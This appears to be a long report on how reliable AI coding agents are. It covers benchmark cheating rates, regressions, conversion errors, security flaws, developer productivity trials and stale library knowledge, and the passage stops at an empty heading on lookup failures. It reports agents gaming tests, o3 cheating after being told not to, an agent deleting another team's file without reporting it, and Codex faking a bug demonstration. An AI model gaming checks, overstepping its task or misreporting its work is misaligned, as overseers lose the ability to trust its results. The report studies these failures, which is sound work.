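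Anthropic's newer models don't consistently cheat more than its older ones. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports a smaller comparison in which Claude 3.7 cheated more than both its predecessor, Claude 3.5, and the later Opus 4. In that comparison, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

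Anthropic has since run its own impossible coding problems on 2026 models. *Reward Hacking*, another summary of the company's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them and the older Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

Most tasks can be done honestly, so the cheating rate on impossible tasks is a poor guide to how often a model cheats in ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in early December 2026, comes closer to measuring that. Agents carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination.

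Cheating, as defined in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), covers more than fooling a test. In one example, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent met this goal by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

These are some of the scores from the tracker and from reports on it:

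| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked in the top seven places. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated far less than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although they may differ from it in size as well as age. OpenAI seems to have improved quickly, given GPT-5.6 Sol's record cheating rate in METR's tests in June. Nobody has published results for all these generations on a single test, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, a cheating rate of about 1% makes a continuing decline at OpenAI unlikely.

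Small differences near the top of the table mean little. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between Astra and the two Claude models.

Cheating is also hard to detect. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on people or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni's alternative is to build shortcuts into the tasks so that software can detect when a model has taken one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor on its cybersecurity tests and describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

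All five leading models that AISI tested cheated at some point, The Next Web reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. By contrast, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and the lowest cheating rate was 0%. Cheating rates depend heavily on how tempting the tester makes the shortcut and what the rules prohibit.

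Agents may cheat more when they work in teams than when they work alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

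The habit also carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. The instruction about visible tests nearly invites cheating, so 33% is probably higher than the rate in normal use. Even so, someone who runs many agents on one project shouldn't assume that Gray Swan's rates apply, and should delete a bad solution from the shared record instead of only marking it as rejected.

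### Damage to code that used to work

Models also make mistakes without cheating, and a cheating rate doesn't include those. One common kind is a **regression**, a change that breaks something that worked before. A regression is easy to see if the project has a test for the old behaviour and someone runs it, but otherwise it's a silent failure.

Standard benchmarks give an agent only one request, so they can't show how well it builds on its own earlier work. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, tested this using the history of 68 real Python projects. Each of their 100 tasks starts from an old version of a project and has a later version as its goal, on average 233 days and 71 saved changes later. One agent looks at which tests fail and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. This cycle repeats up to 20 times.

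The score rewards progress and penalises breaking working code. Suppose the old version passes 100 tests and the later one passes 120. An agent that gets the code to pass 110 has closed half the gap, so it scores 0.5 for that round. If only 90 tests pass, it scores −0.1, because it has lost a tenth of the tests that passed before. The overall score averages all the rounds and can give later ones more weight, which favours agents whose early work makes later changes easier.

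Across 20 models from eight companies, a company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and models released in 2026 improved the most. This is direct evidence against a general decline.

Most of the models still broke something in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, completed more than half of the tasks without a regression. The measure is strict because one broken test in any round counts against the whole task. If every task ran for 20 rounds, an agent that caused a regression in 7% of rounds would complete about 23% of tasks without one, and an agent that did so in 3% of rounds would complete about 54%. Human programmers break tests too, so the figures are better for comparing models than for showing that models are worse than people.

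On the problems they solved, 15 of the 20 models also beat the human programmers on an automatic check of surface style, such as line length and naming. But all 20 did worse than the humans on an index of how easy code is to maintain, which accounts for how complicated its logic is. Such code can pass all its current tests and still be harder to change later.

In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in chat. They gave six models 542 short Python tasks, each followed by seven further requests, for example to check for invalid input, accept numbers written as text, or make the code faster. After each reply, they reran the original tests.

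Depending on the model, the code for 40% to 73% of tasks passed fewer of the original tests at the end than at the start. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from 76.1% to 31.6%. For five of the six models, the biggest drop came with the second or third request. Models often added checks that were too strict, so the code began to reject input it had handled correctly before. New code that conflicted with the old caused more failures than forgetting an earlier request.

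These models are well behind the current ones, and they couldn't run tests themselves in the experiment, which coding agents now routinely do. The remedy the study tested is therefore more useful than the rates it reported. When Ma and colleagues reran the earlier tests after each reply and gave the model one chance to redo any change that broke them, DeepSeek-V3's final score rose from 75.8% to 87.9%. They used the same tests to catch the damage and to calculate the score, so a project with fewer tests would gain less.

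### Changed meaning in converted code

Companies often ask AI tools to convert old programs to a newer version of a programming language. Some mistakes, such as calling a removed function or importing an invented package, are obvious because they usually stop the program at once. Others change what the program does without stopping it.

Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2, which drops the remainder when dividing whole numbers, but 2.5 in Python 3. A correct conversion from Python 2 to Python 3 has to replace `/` with `//` to keep the old behaviour. If a model leaves the line unchanged, the code still runs but gives a different answer.

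*Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tested how well 11 models converted 60 short pieces of Python 2 code to Python 3. Twenty contained traps like this one, 20 used features that Python 3 had renamed or removed, and 20 needed no real change. Each model converted every piece under three prompts. The converted code behaved differently from the original in 39.7% of the trap cases and 7.0% of the cases that needed no real change. Most models rarely made errors in the latter group, where two models accounted for 40 of the 46 errors.

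The 39.7% depends on a strict definition of a change. Dividing 4 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.0 in Python 3, and the researchers counted that as a change. If the two results count as equal, the rate falls to about 26.7%. The strict definition is reasonable because 2.0 can cause an error later where a program needs an integer, but many users would never notice the difference.

Models were unreliable at checking their own work. Reddy and colleagues showed each model the old code and its own conversion, without revealing who had written it, and asked whether the behaviour was the same. The models approved 83 of their 262 errors in the trap cases, or 31.7%. Several models caught all of their errors, but one caught none. In one case, that model correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide differently, then concluded that the behaviour hadn't changed because the code still used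 the same symbol.

A more careful-sounding prompt didn't help either. The error rate was highest, at about 32%, when the prompt mentioned that other programs depended on the code, and lowest, at about 19%, with a plain instruction to preserve behaviour. The 11 models included GPT-5.1 and much older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku, and neither price nor capability predicted the error rate well. The study therefore shows a kind of mistake to look for, but not how often current models make it.

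The safest check is to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results, including whether each number is whole. A coding agent can do this itself if it has access to both versions of Python, but the user should make sure that it ran both programs. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a convincing video in which Codex seemed to show a feature working before a change and failing after it. When the programmer tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake it.

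### Security flaws

A program can do everything its user asks and still let an attacker in. For instance, a login page may work for honest users but paste whatever anyone types straight into a database command, which lets an attacker type a command of their own. Ordinary tests don't check for this flaw, so training on them does little to teach a model to avoid it.

The security company Veracode has repeatedly tested models on 80 short coding tasks, each of which can be solved safely or unsafely. Its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* covered more than 100 models and found a known type of security flaw in 45% of their solutions. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was hardly any safer. In an October 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models were an exception, producing safe code about 70% of the time, while most other models stayed between 50% and 60%.

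Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, so it benefits from alarming results, and it used its own scanner to determine which solutions were unsafe. BaxBench, a benchmark that Vero and colleagues published in 2025, avoids both problems because it is academic and tests programs by attacking them. In each of its 392 tasks, a model writes the server side of a web application. The researchers first test whether the program works, then try to break into it. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original study, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs.

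In both tests, working code from models of that period was often unsafe. Veracode's results suggest that security improved more slowly than the ability to write working code, at least until the GPT-5 reasoning models. Neither set of results covers the models of late 2026, which may well be safer because vendors have worked hard to train them to find security flaws. But finding flaws when asked is a different task from avoiding them while writing other code, so code from a model that scores well at finding flaws still needs a security review.

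## What maintainers, repositories and timed developers show

A programmer whose tool fixes a bug in five minutes still has to decide what to build, check the result, get a colleague to approve it and maintain the code afterwards. Benchmarks mostly measure the fixing. If writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's week and a new model halves that time, the programmer saves 15% of the week, minus any extra time spent reviewing the new code. Benchmark scores can therefore rise quickly while programmers get only a little more done, or even while their software gets worse.

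Researchers have measured the rest of the job by asking maintainers to judge AI-written code, timing developers at work, and following projects that adopted AI tools. Most of these studies ran once, on tools from 2024 or 2025. They show how useful those tools were, but only repeating them with newer tools can show a trend.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

On most shared projects, a programmer submits a change as a **pull request**, which a maintainer reads and either merges into the project or sends back. SWE-bench uses tests instead of a maintainer to judge changes. In METR (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn and two other Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

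The maintainers would have merged only 68% of a sample of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. METR allowed for this by dividing acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The unadjusted share was between half and two thirds, depending on the model, according to the trade publication LeadDev.

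The reasons for rejection changed from one Claude model to the next. Maintainers accepted many more solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Acceptance rose little with Opus 4, but many of its failures were now due only to poor code quality, such as bad style. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially worse than the Claude models.

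METR estimated that acceptance was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when only the leading model at each date is included. It also reverses for scikit-learn. The study is good evidence that test scores overstate how much code is ready to use, but weak evidence that the gap is growing. Its newest model was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

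Each model also had only one attempt and got no feedback, which is unusual in real work. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites research in which projects eventually merged more than 80% of pull requests made with Claude Code, and fewer than half needed further changes by a person. The two results are compatible because a developer can throw away a bad attempt before anyone else sees it and can revise a mediocre one after a reviewer complains.

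FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, is meant to grade code as a maintainer would. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Every task has **blockers**, requirements that a maintainer would insist on before merging. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and the others earn points for qualities such as readable code. The score is therefore lower than the share of solutions a maintainer would accept. If a model clears the blockers on half the tasks and earns 80% of the points on those, it scores 40%.

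In one task, the model has to write a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text, so ordinary tests can't detect the fault. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there, so the maintainer had decided that this fault should block a merge. Some maintainers would probably merge the code and fix it themselves.

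Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported a score of 54.6% for Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 of the benchmark. Cognition had revised the benchmark since June, so neither the 3-point gain over Opus 4.8's score on the full set nor the 20-point gain over its score on the hardest 100 measures the improvement between the models.

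Version 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter requirements, and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models, so it has an interest in the results. Still, its SWE-2 model dropped from third of six models on version 1.1, with 50.0%, to last on version 2.0, with 23.9%. GPT-6 Astra fell only from 53.3% to 42.8%.

### Developers timed with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI tools slow programmers down comes from a METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers finished 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5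 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The models lacked information about the projects' unwritten rules. They were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. Better models could reduce some of these problems, but a developer's knowledge of a project would remain an advantage.

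METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
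| From August 2025 | 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which now paid $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

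For example, suppose ten tasks each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three, so the true average saving is 22%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks the new figures probably understate how much AI helped. The size of the error is also hard to judge because some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same bias. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

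The effect of AI probably changed direction, since the results moved towards a speed-up and the main bias would have hidden part of it. But both new intervals include zero effect, so the trial doesn't establish that AI was saving these developers time.

A later pilot avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is the most direct evidence that a newer model helps people more than an older one, but it covers only one task, of a kind where progress is easy to measure.

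Workers report larger gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts the gain is that large. People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so counting the hours saved on those tasks can overstate the benefit.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects instead of single tasks. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, found 806 GitHub projects containing a Cursor settings file and used the file's date as the date of adoption. Most had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The team compared them with 1,380 projects that had no such file but used the same programming languages and had similar activity beforehand.

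They then compared how the two groups changed. If warnings rose by 60% in the Cursor projects and 20% in the others, the estimated effect would be 1.6 divided by 1.2, or an increase of about 33%. This removes any trend that affects both groups equally, but not the effects of other changes a team may make around the time it adopts Cursor. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to normal practice, not the effect of AI as a whole.

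Projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The projects also had lasting increases of 30% in warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for possible problems, and 42% in **cognitive complexity**, an estimate of how hard code is to follow.

Much of this increase came from the amount of code. When He and colleagues controlled for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. A project that grew as fast without Cursor would have had about as many warnings.

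However, AI may use more code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI. If the extra lines add nothing useful, adjusting for code size hides part of the tool's harm.

More complex code does not necessarily have more defects, since a tangled function can still give the right answer. SonarQube also raises false alarms, and He and colleagues acknowledge that complexity measures designed for human-written code may not suit code from AI. The measures are a better indication of how hard a program will be to change later than of whether it works today.

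*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) directly tests whether agent-written code is harder to change later. The researchers take a human solution and an agent's solution that pass the same tests, then ask an agent to make a further change to each. In some cases the change works on the human code but fails on the agent's. They conclude that agent-written code creates extra work that builds up as people extend it, which makes the rise in complexity harder to dismiss.

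*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people working on the same projects, and follows the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from the people.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the Cursor study. It used a similar design for projects that received their first pull request from an agent. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, but output grew substantially only in projects with no sign of earlier AI use. Warnings rose less than in the Cursor study, which might mean that the tools had improved, but the study can't show that because it looked at different products and projects. Both studies compare projects that adopted a tool with projects that didn't, rather than an old model with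 a new one.

### How software can get worse while models improve

Software can get worse even when the coding model improves, because the team may produce more changes. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month without review, and 10 of them are faulty. A better model cuts the fault rate from 10% to 7%, but the team now produces 200 changes, so 14 are faulty. If the team had reviewers who caught six of the ten faults before but only half of the fourteen now, because they have twice as much to read, the number reaching customers would rise from four to seven.

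Use of AI coding tools has grown. Epoch AI examined 7,524 merged pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex project from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days people contributed, one person's output for the day would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made these time estimates, which measure the amount of work, not its quality.

Companies have struggled to review the extra code that AI coding agents produce. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies up to March 2026. After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants had raised code output much less. However, the number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took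 longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Figures from Faros AI, which collects data from engineering teams, are more worrying. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. More pull requests alone would not raise the rate of incidents per pull request, but larger changes, hurried reviews or worse code from the model could.

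A team's own records can help to tell these causes apart:

| What changed | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The model got worse | More faults than the older model produces on the same tasks, with the same settings |
| People used it more | More faults in total, but no more per change |
| Changes got larger | More faults per change, but no more per thousand lines |
| Review got thinner | No more faults in submitted code, but more discovered after merging |

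Several of these can happen at once, and harder tasks would also raise the fault rate.

Working practices may matter as much as the choice of model. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that after projects adopted agents, quality suffered less in those that kept written instructions for AI tools with their code. Careful teams are probably more likely to write such instructions, so the files may not explain the whole difference. Every Cursor project in the Carnegie Mellon study had a settings file of this kind, and complexity still rose.

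## Wrong technical advice about libraries, and what looking up the documentation changes

Most programs rely on libraries that other people keep changing, so a coding model can write logical code that calls a function that no longer exists. Newer models make fewer mistakes about functions that have changed. But models tested in 2026 still invented packages about as often as the better models of 2024, and they often recommended library versions that were years old. Looking up the documentation helps if the tool finds the right page. Running the code and reading the error message has helped more in tests, although some of these mistakes produce no error.

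### Why knowledge of libraries goes stale

These two lines of Python use Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, to run a circuit:

```
from qiskit import execute
job = execute(circuit, backend)
```

The lines of code work in Qiskit 0.43, from April 2023. By version 2.0, from March 2025, Qiskit's developers had removed `execute`, so the first line fails with an import error. A program now has to prepare the circuit with `transpile` and then call `backend.run`.

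Models miss library changes made after their knowledge cutoff, but they also get older changes wrong, including ones made well before the cutoff, because old code stays online. If the training data contains 9,000 programs that use `execute` and 500 that use its replacement, the model will tend to use `execute`.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on functions from 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Some functions stayed the same across versions, while others were added, removed or given different parameters. The models could not use tools or, in the main tests, reason before answering. They scored about the same for every version on unchanged functions, but their scores on changed functions fell as the versions got newer. This happened even with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training cutoffs came after every version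 in the test, probably because people had written less code for the newer versions by the time the models were trained.

Telling the models which library version to write for made almost no difference. Even when three of them were allowed to reason before answering, it added only 1.7 to 2.8 points on changed PyTorch functions. An instruction such as "use PyTorch 2.4" specifies the version but doesn't supply the facts the model is missing.

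### Whether newer models know more

The same test included five OpenAI models, with these average scores:

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |

Neither score improved for three generations, and then both jumped. Anthropic's and Google's newer models also did better than their older ones. GPT-5.4 also invented far fewer functions than GPT-5.1. When asked to name a changed PyTorch function from its description, GPT-5.1 gave a name found in none of the versions 34.2% of the time, compared with 5.0% for GPT-5.4.

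Part of the gain must come from later cutoffs. Cipollone and colleagues didn't compare generations at an equal distance from their cutoffs, so their results can't separate the effect of a better model from that of a more recent one. But their figures suggest that recency explains only part of the gain. For models whose cutoff fell within the test period, scores on changed functions were about 8 points lower after the cutoff than before it. GPT-5.4 scored almost 15 points higher than GPT-5.1 on changed functions, and 8 points higher on unchanged ones.

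### Invented packages

Kabir and colleagues gave the first version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and found many errors in its answers. That model is long obsolete, and the questions covered programming in general, not just libraries.

Spracklen and colleagues ran a narrower, more easily repeated test of how often models refer to packages that don't exist. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% from open models.

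Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, invented 4.8%, so the best open models seem to have caught up. The commercial models had hardly improved, since GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, already had a rate of 3.6%.

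Even that comparison may make the newer models look better than they are, because Churilov counted more carefully. Programs that use the package scikit-learn import it under the name `sklearn`, which a careless count mistakes for an invented package. An earlier count of the same answers made this mistake and used an out-of-date list of packages. It gave 4.6% to 6.1%, close to the commercial average of 2024. On the other hand, two of the five newer models were small and cheap, and none of the five could look anything up. An agent that checks the package registry should do better.

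An invented package usually does no harm, because the installer can't find it. But an attacker can register the name first and fill the package with malware, which is called slopsquatting. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' tools. The attack still seems uncommon. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

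Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names small local models hallucinated already existed on PyPI, Python's public registry, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Some of its prompts were designed to provoke mistakes, so the share may be lower in ordinary use. It is safer to follow the installation instructions on the library's own website.

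### Old versions of real packages

A model can also name the right package but a bad version of it. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, covering 267 Python libraries. In the main test, each model had to write a version number next to every library it imported.

The models gave a nonexistent version for about 11% of the libraries. When the version did exist, they often repeated the same few releases. For example, three quarters of the version numbers for requests, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0. The typical version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff.

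A later training cutoff didn't necessarily lead a model to recommend much newer releases. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had a cutoff 13 months later than Qwen3-235B's, but the release it typically chose was only three months newer. The researchers got both cutoffs by asking the models, which is unreliable, but a model can evidently learn about new releases and still recommend old ones.

Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks involved at least one library version with a publicly known vulnerability, and most of those vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff. These figures overstate the harm from the models' choices, because when a model named no version, the researchers assumed the latest release and counted its vulnerabilities too. That is probably why the most common vulnerable version was Django 6.0.1, which was too new to be in most of the models' training data.

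In one test, GPT-5.4 named a version for 95% of libraries, and 46% of its tasks had a known vulnerability. In a second test, which asked for a separate list of requirements, it named versions for only 6% of libraries, and 28% of its tasks had a known vulnerability. The versions it chose may therefore account for roughly 18 of the 46 percentage points. A vulnerability matters only if the program uses the affected part of the library.

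Old versions also cause installation failures. Python 3.12 removed `distutils`, a module that many older packages need for installation. On a second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek V3.2's answers installed and passed an automatic check for mismatched calls under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12. The code itself was often fine. Trying neighbouring releases of the library, without changing the code, fixed between 17% and 55% of the installation failures the researchers examined.

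Asking the models to avoid vulnerable versions had almost no effect. GPT-5.4's share of affected tasks fell from 46% to 44%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 51% to 55%. Wang, Wu and colleagues then used a vulnerability database to pick the safest version of each library and listed those versions in the prompt. This cut the shares to 11% and 15%.

### Code for a particular version of Qiskit

Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, tested whether models could write for a version named in the prompt. They gave 17 models 50 tasks for each of three Qiskit versions, with three attempts at each, and ran the code. These are the success rates of four of the models:

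| Model | Qiskit 0.43 (April 2023) | Qiskit 1.3 (November 2024) | Qiskit 2.0 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.0% | 43.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.3% | 26.7% | 70.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.7% | 51.3% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35.3% | 4.0% | 12.7% |

Llama 3.3's training data ended in December 2023, before the two later versions were released, and it scored much lower on them. The other three models had cutoffs after the release of 2.0, but they are also stronger in general, so the study can't show how much of their advantage comes from training on the newer versions.

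All the models did worst or close to worst on version 1.3, but the scoring may exaggerate the problem. The researchers counted code as a failure if it ran correctly but produced a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed in a later version. Such warnings made up 284 of Opus 4.7's 485 failures across the whole experiment. When GPT-5.4 ran inside Codex, the code it wrote for version 1.3 succeeded only 25% of the time in that version, but 69% of the time in 2.0. Much of that code was evidently usable, though not in the version the user had asked for. However, the tests were lenient in that they mostly checked whether the code ran and returned a result, not whether it built the right circuit.

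### How documentation retrieval works

If a model's memory is out of date, the obvious remedy is to show it the current documentation. A common form of **retrieval augmentation** works like this:

1. **Index.** Software splits the documentation into passages. A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, an **embedding**, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The index should also record the library and version that each passage describes.
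2. **Query.** The harness or the coding model writes a search query, such as "run a circuit on a backend", and the software makes an embedding of that too.
3. **Select.** The software scores every passage against the query and keeps the best few. A common score is cosine similarity, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), where q and p are the embeddings of the query and the passage.
4. **Insert.** The harness puts the selected passages into the text that the model receives with the user's request.
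5. **Generate.** The model writes the code as usual, but with the correct function name now in front of it.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the query is (0.8, 0.6), a passage about `backend.run` is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about saving files is (0.6, −0.8). All three have length 1, so the score is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. The first passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the software keeps the first.

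Some systems match words instead, giving more weight to rare ones. Web search follows the same steps with a far larger index, which includes unreliable pages.

### Results with and without documentation

*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai et al., 2024) tested models by giving them the right documentation pages directly, which shows the most that perfect retrieval could do for the models of that time. On 1,000 data-science problems, GPT-4o solved 52.7% without the documentation and 51.2% with it, while the weaker CodeLlama-7B improved from 21.8% to 26.1%. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o had already memorised these popular libraries. On a harder set of problems that used a wider range of libraries, GPT-4o's score rose from 20.7% to 27.6% with the documentation.

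The study's most striking result was on SWE-bench Lite, where GPT-4o's score rose from 2.3% to 30.7% when it was given the files that the human fix had changed. The study counted these files as "documents", but the gain shows how much it helps to know where in a project the problem is, rather than how much it helps to read a manual.

Documentation should help more when a library has changed. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests this case with 328 problems, each of which depends on a change in one of 26 Python libraries. In one problem, the model has to draw a chart with seaborn 0.13.0, which had replaced the parameter `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, but GPT-4o-mini used `bw`. When the researchers retrieved three passages of documentation for each problem, five leading commercial models improved by 6 to 10 points. The best result in this part of the study, from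 Claude Sonnet 4, was still 59.4%.

A library's source code can be more useful than its documentation. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) asked models about well-known Python libraries, using questions designed so that only the documentation contained the full answer. The models scored between 0.56 and 0.68 out of 1 from memory alone. Access to the code added 0.23 on average, and the documentation added another 0.07. An agent can often read the source code on the user's computer, where it is certain to be the version the program will use.

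In the May 2026 study, getting the library versions right also mattered more than retrieving documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.3% of the tasks with tests when it chose the versions itself and 45.9% when Wang, Wu and colleagues supplied the list of safe ones. Its score fell to 41.9% when they also added descriptions of 20 functions from those versions, picked by a word-matching search. The descriptions lowered the scores of six of the ten models and raised the others by less than 2 points.

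### How lookup goes wrong

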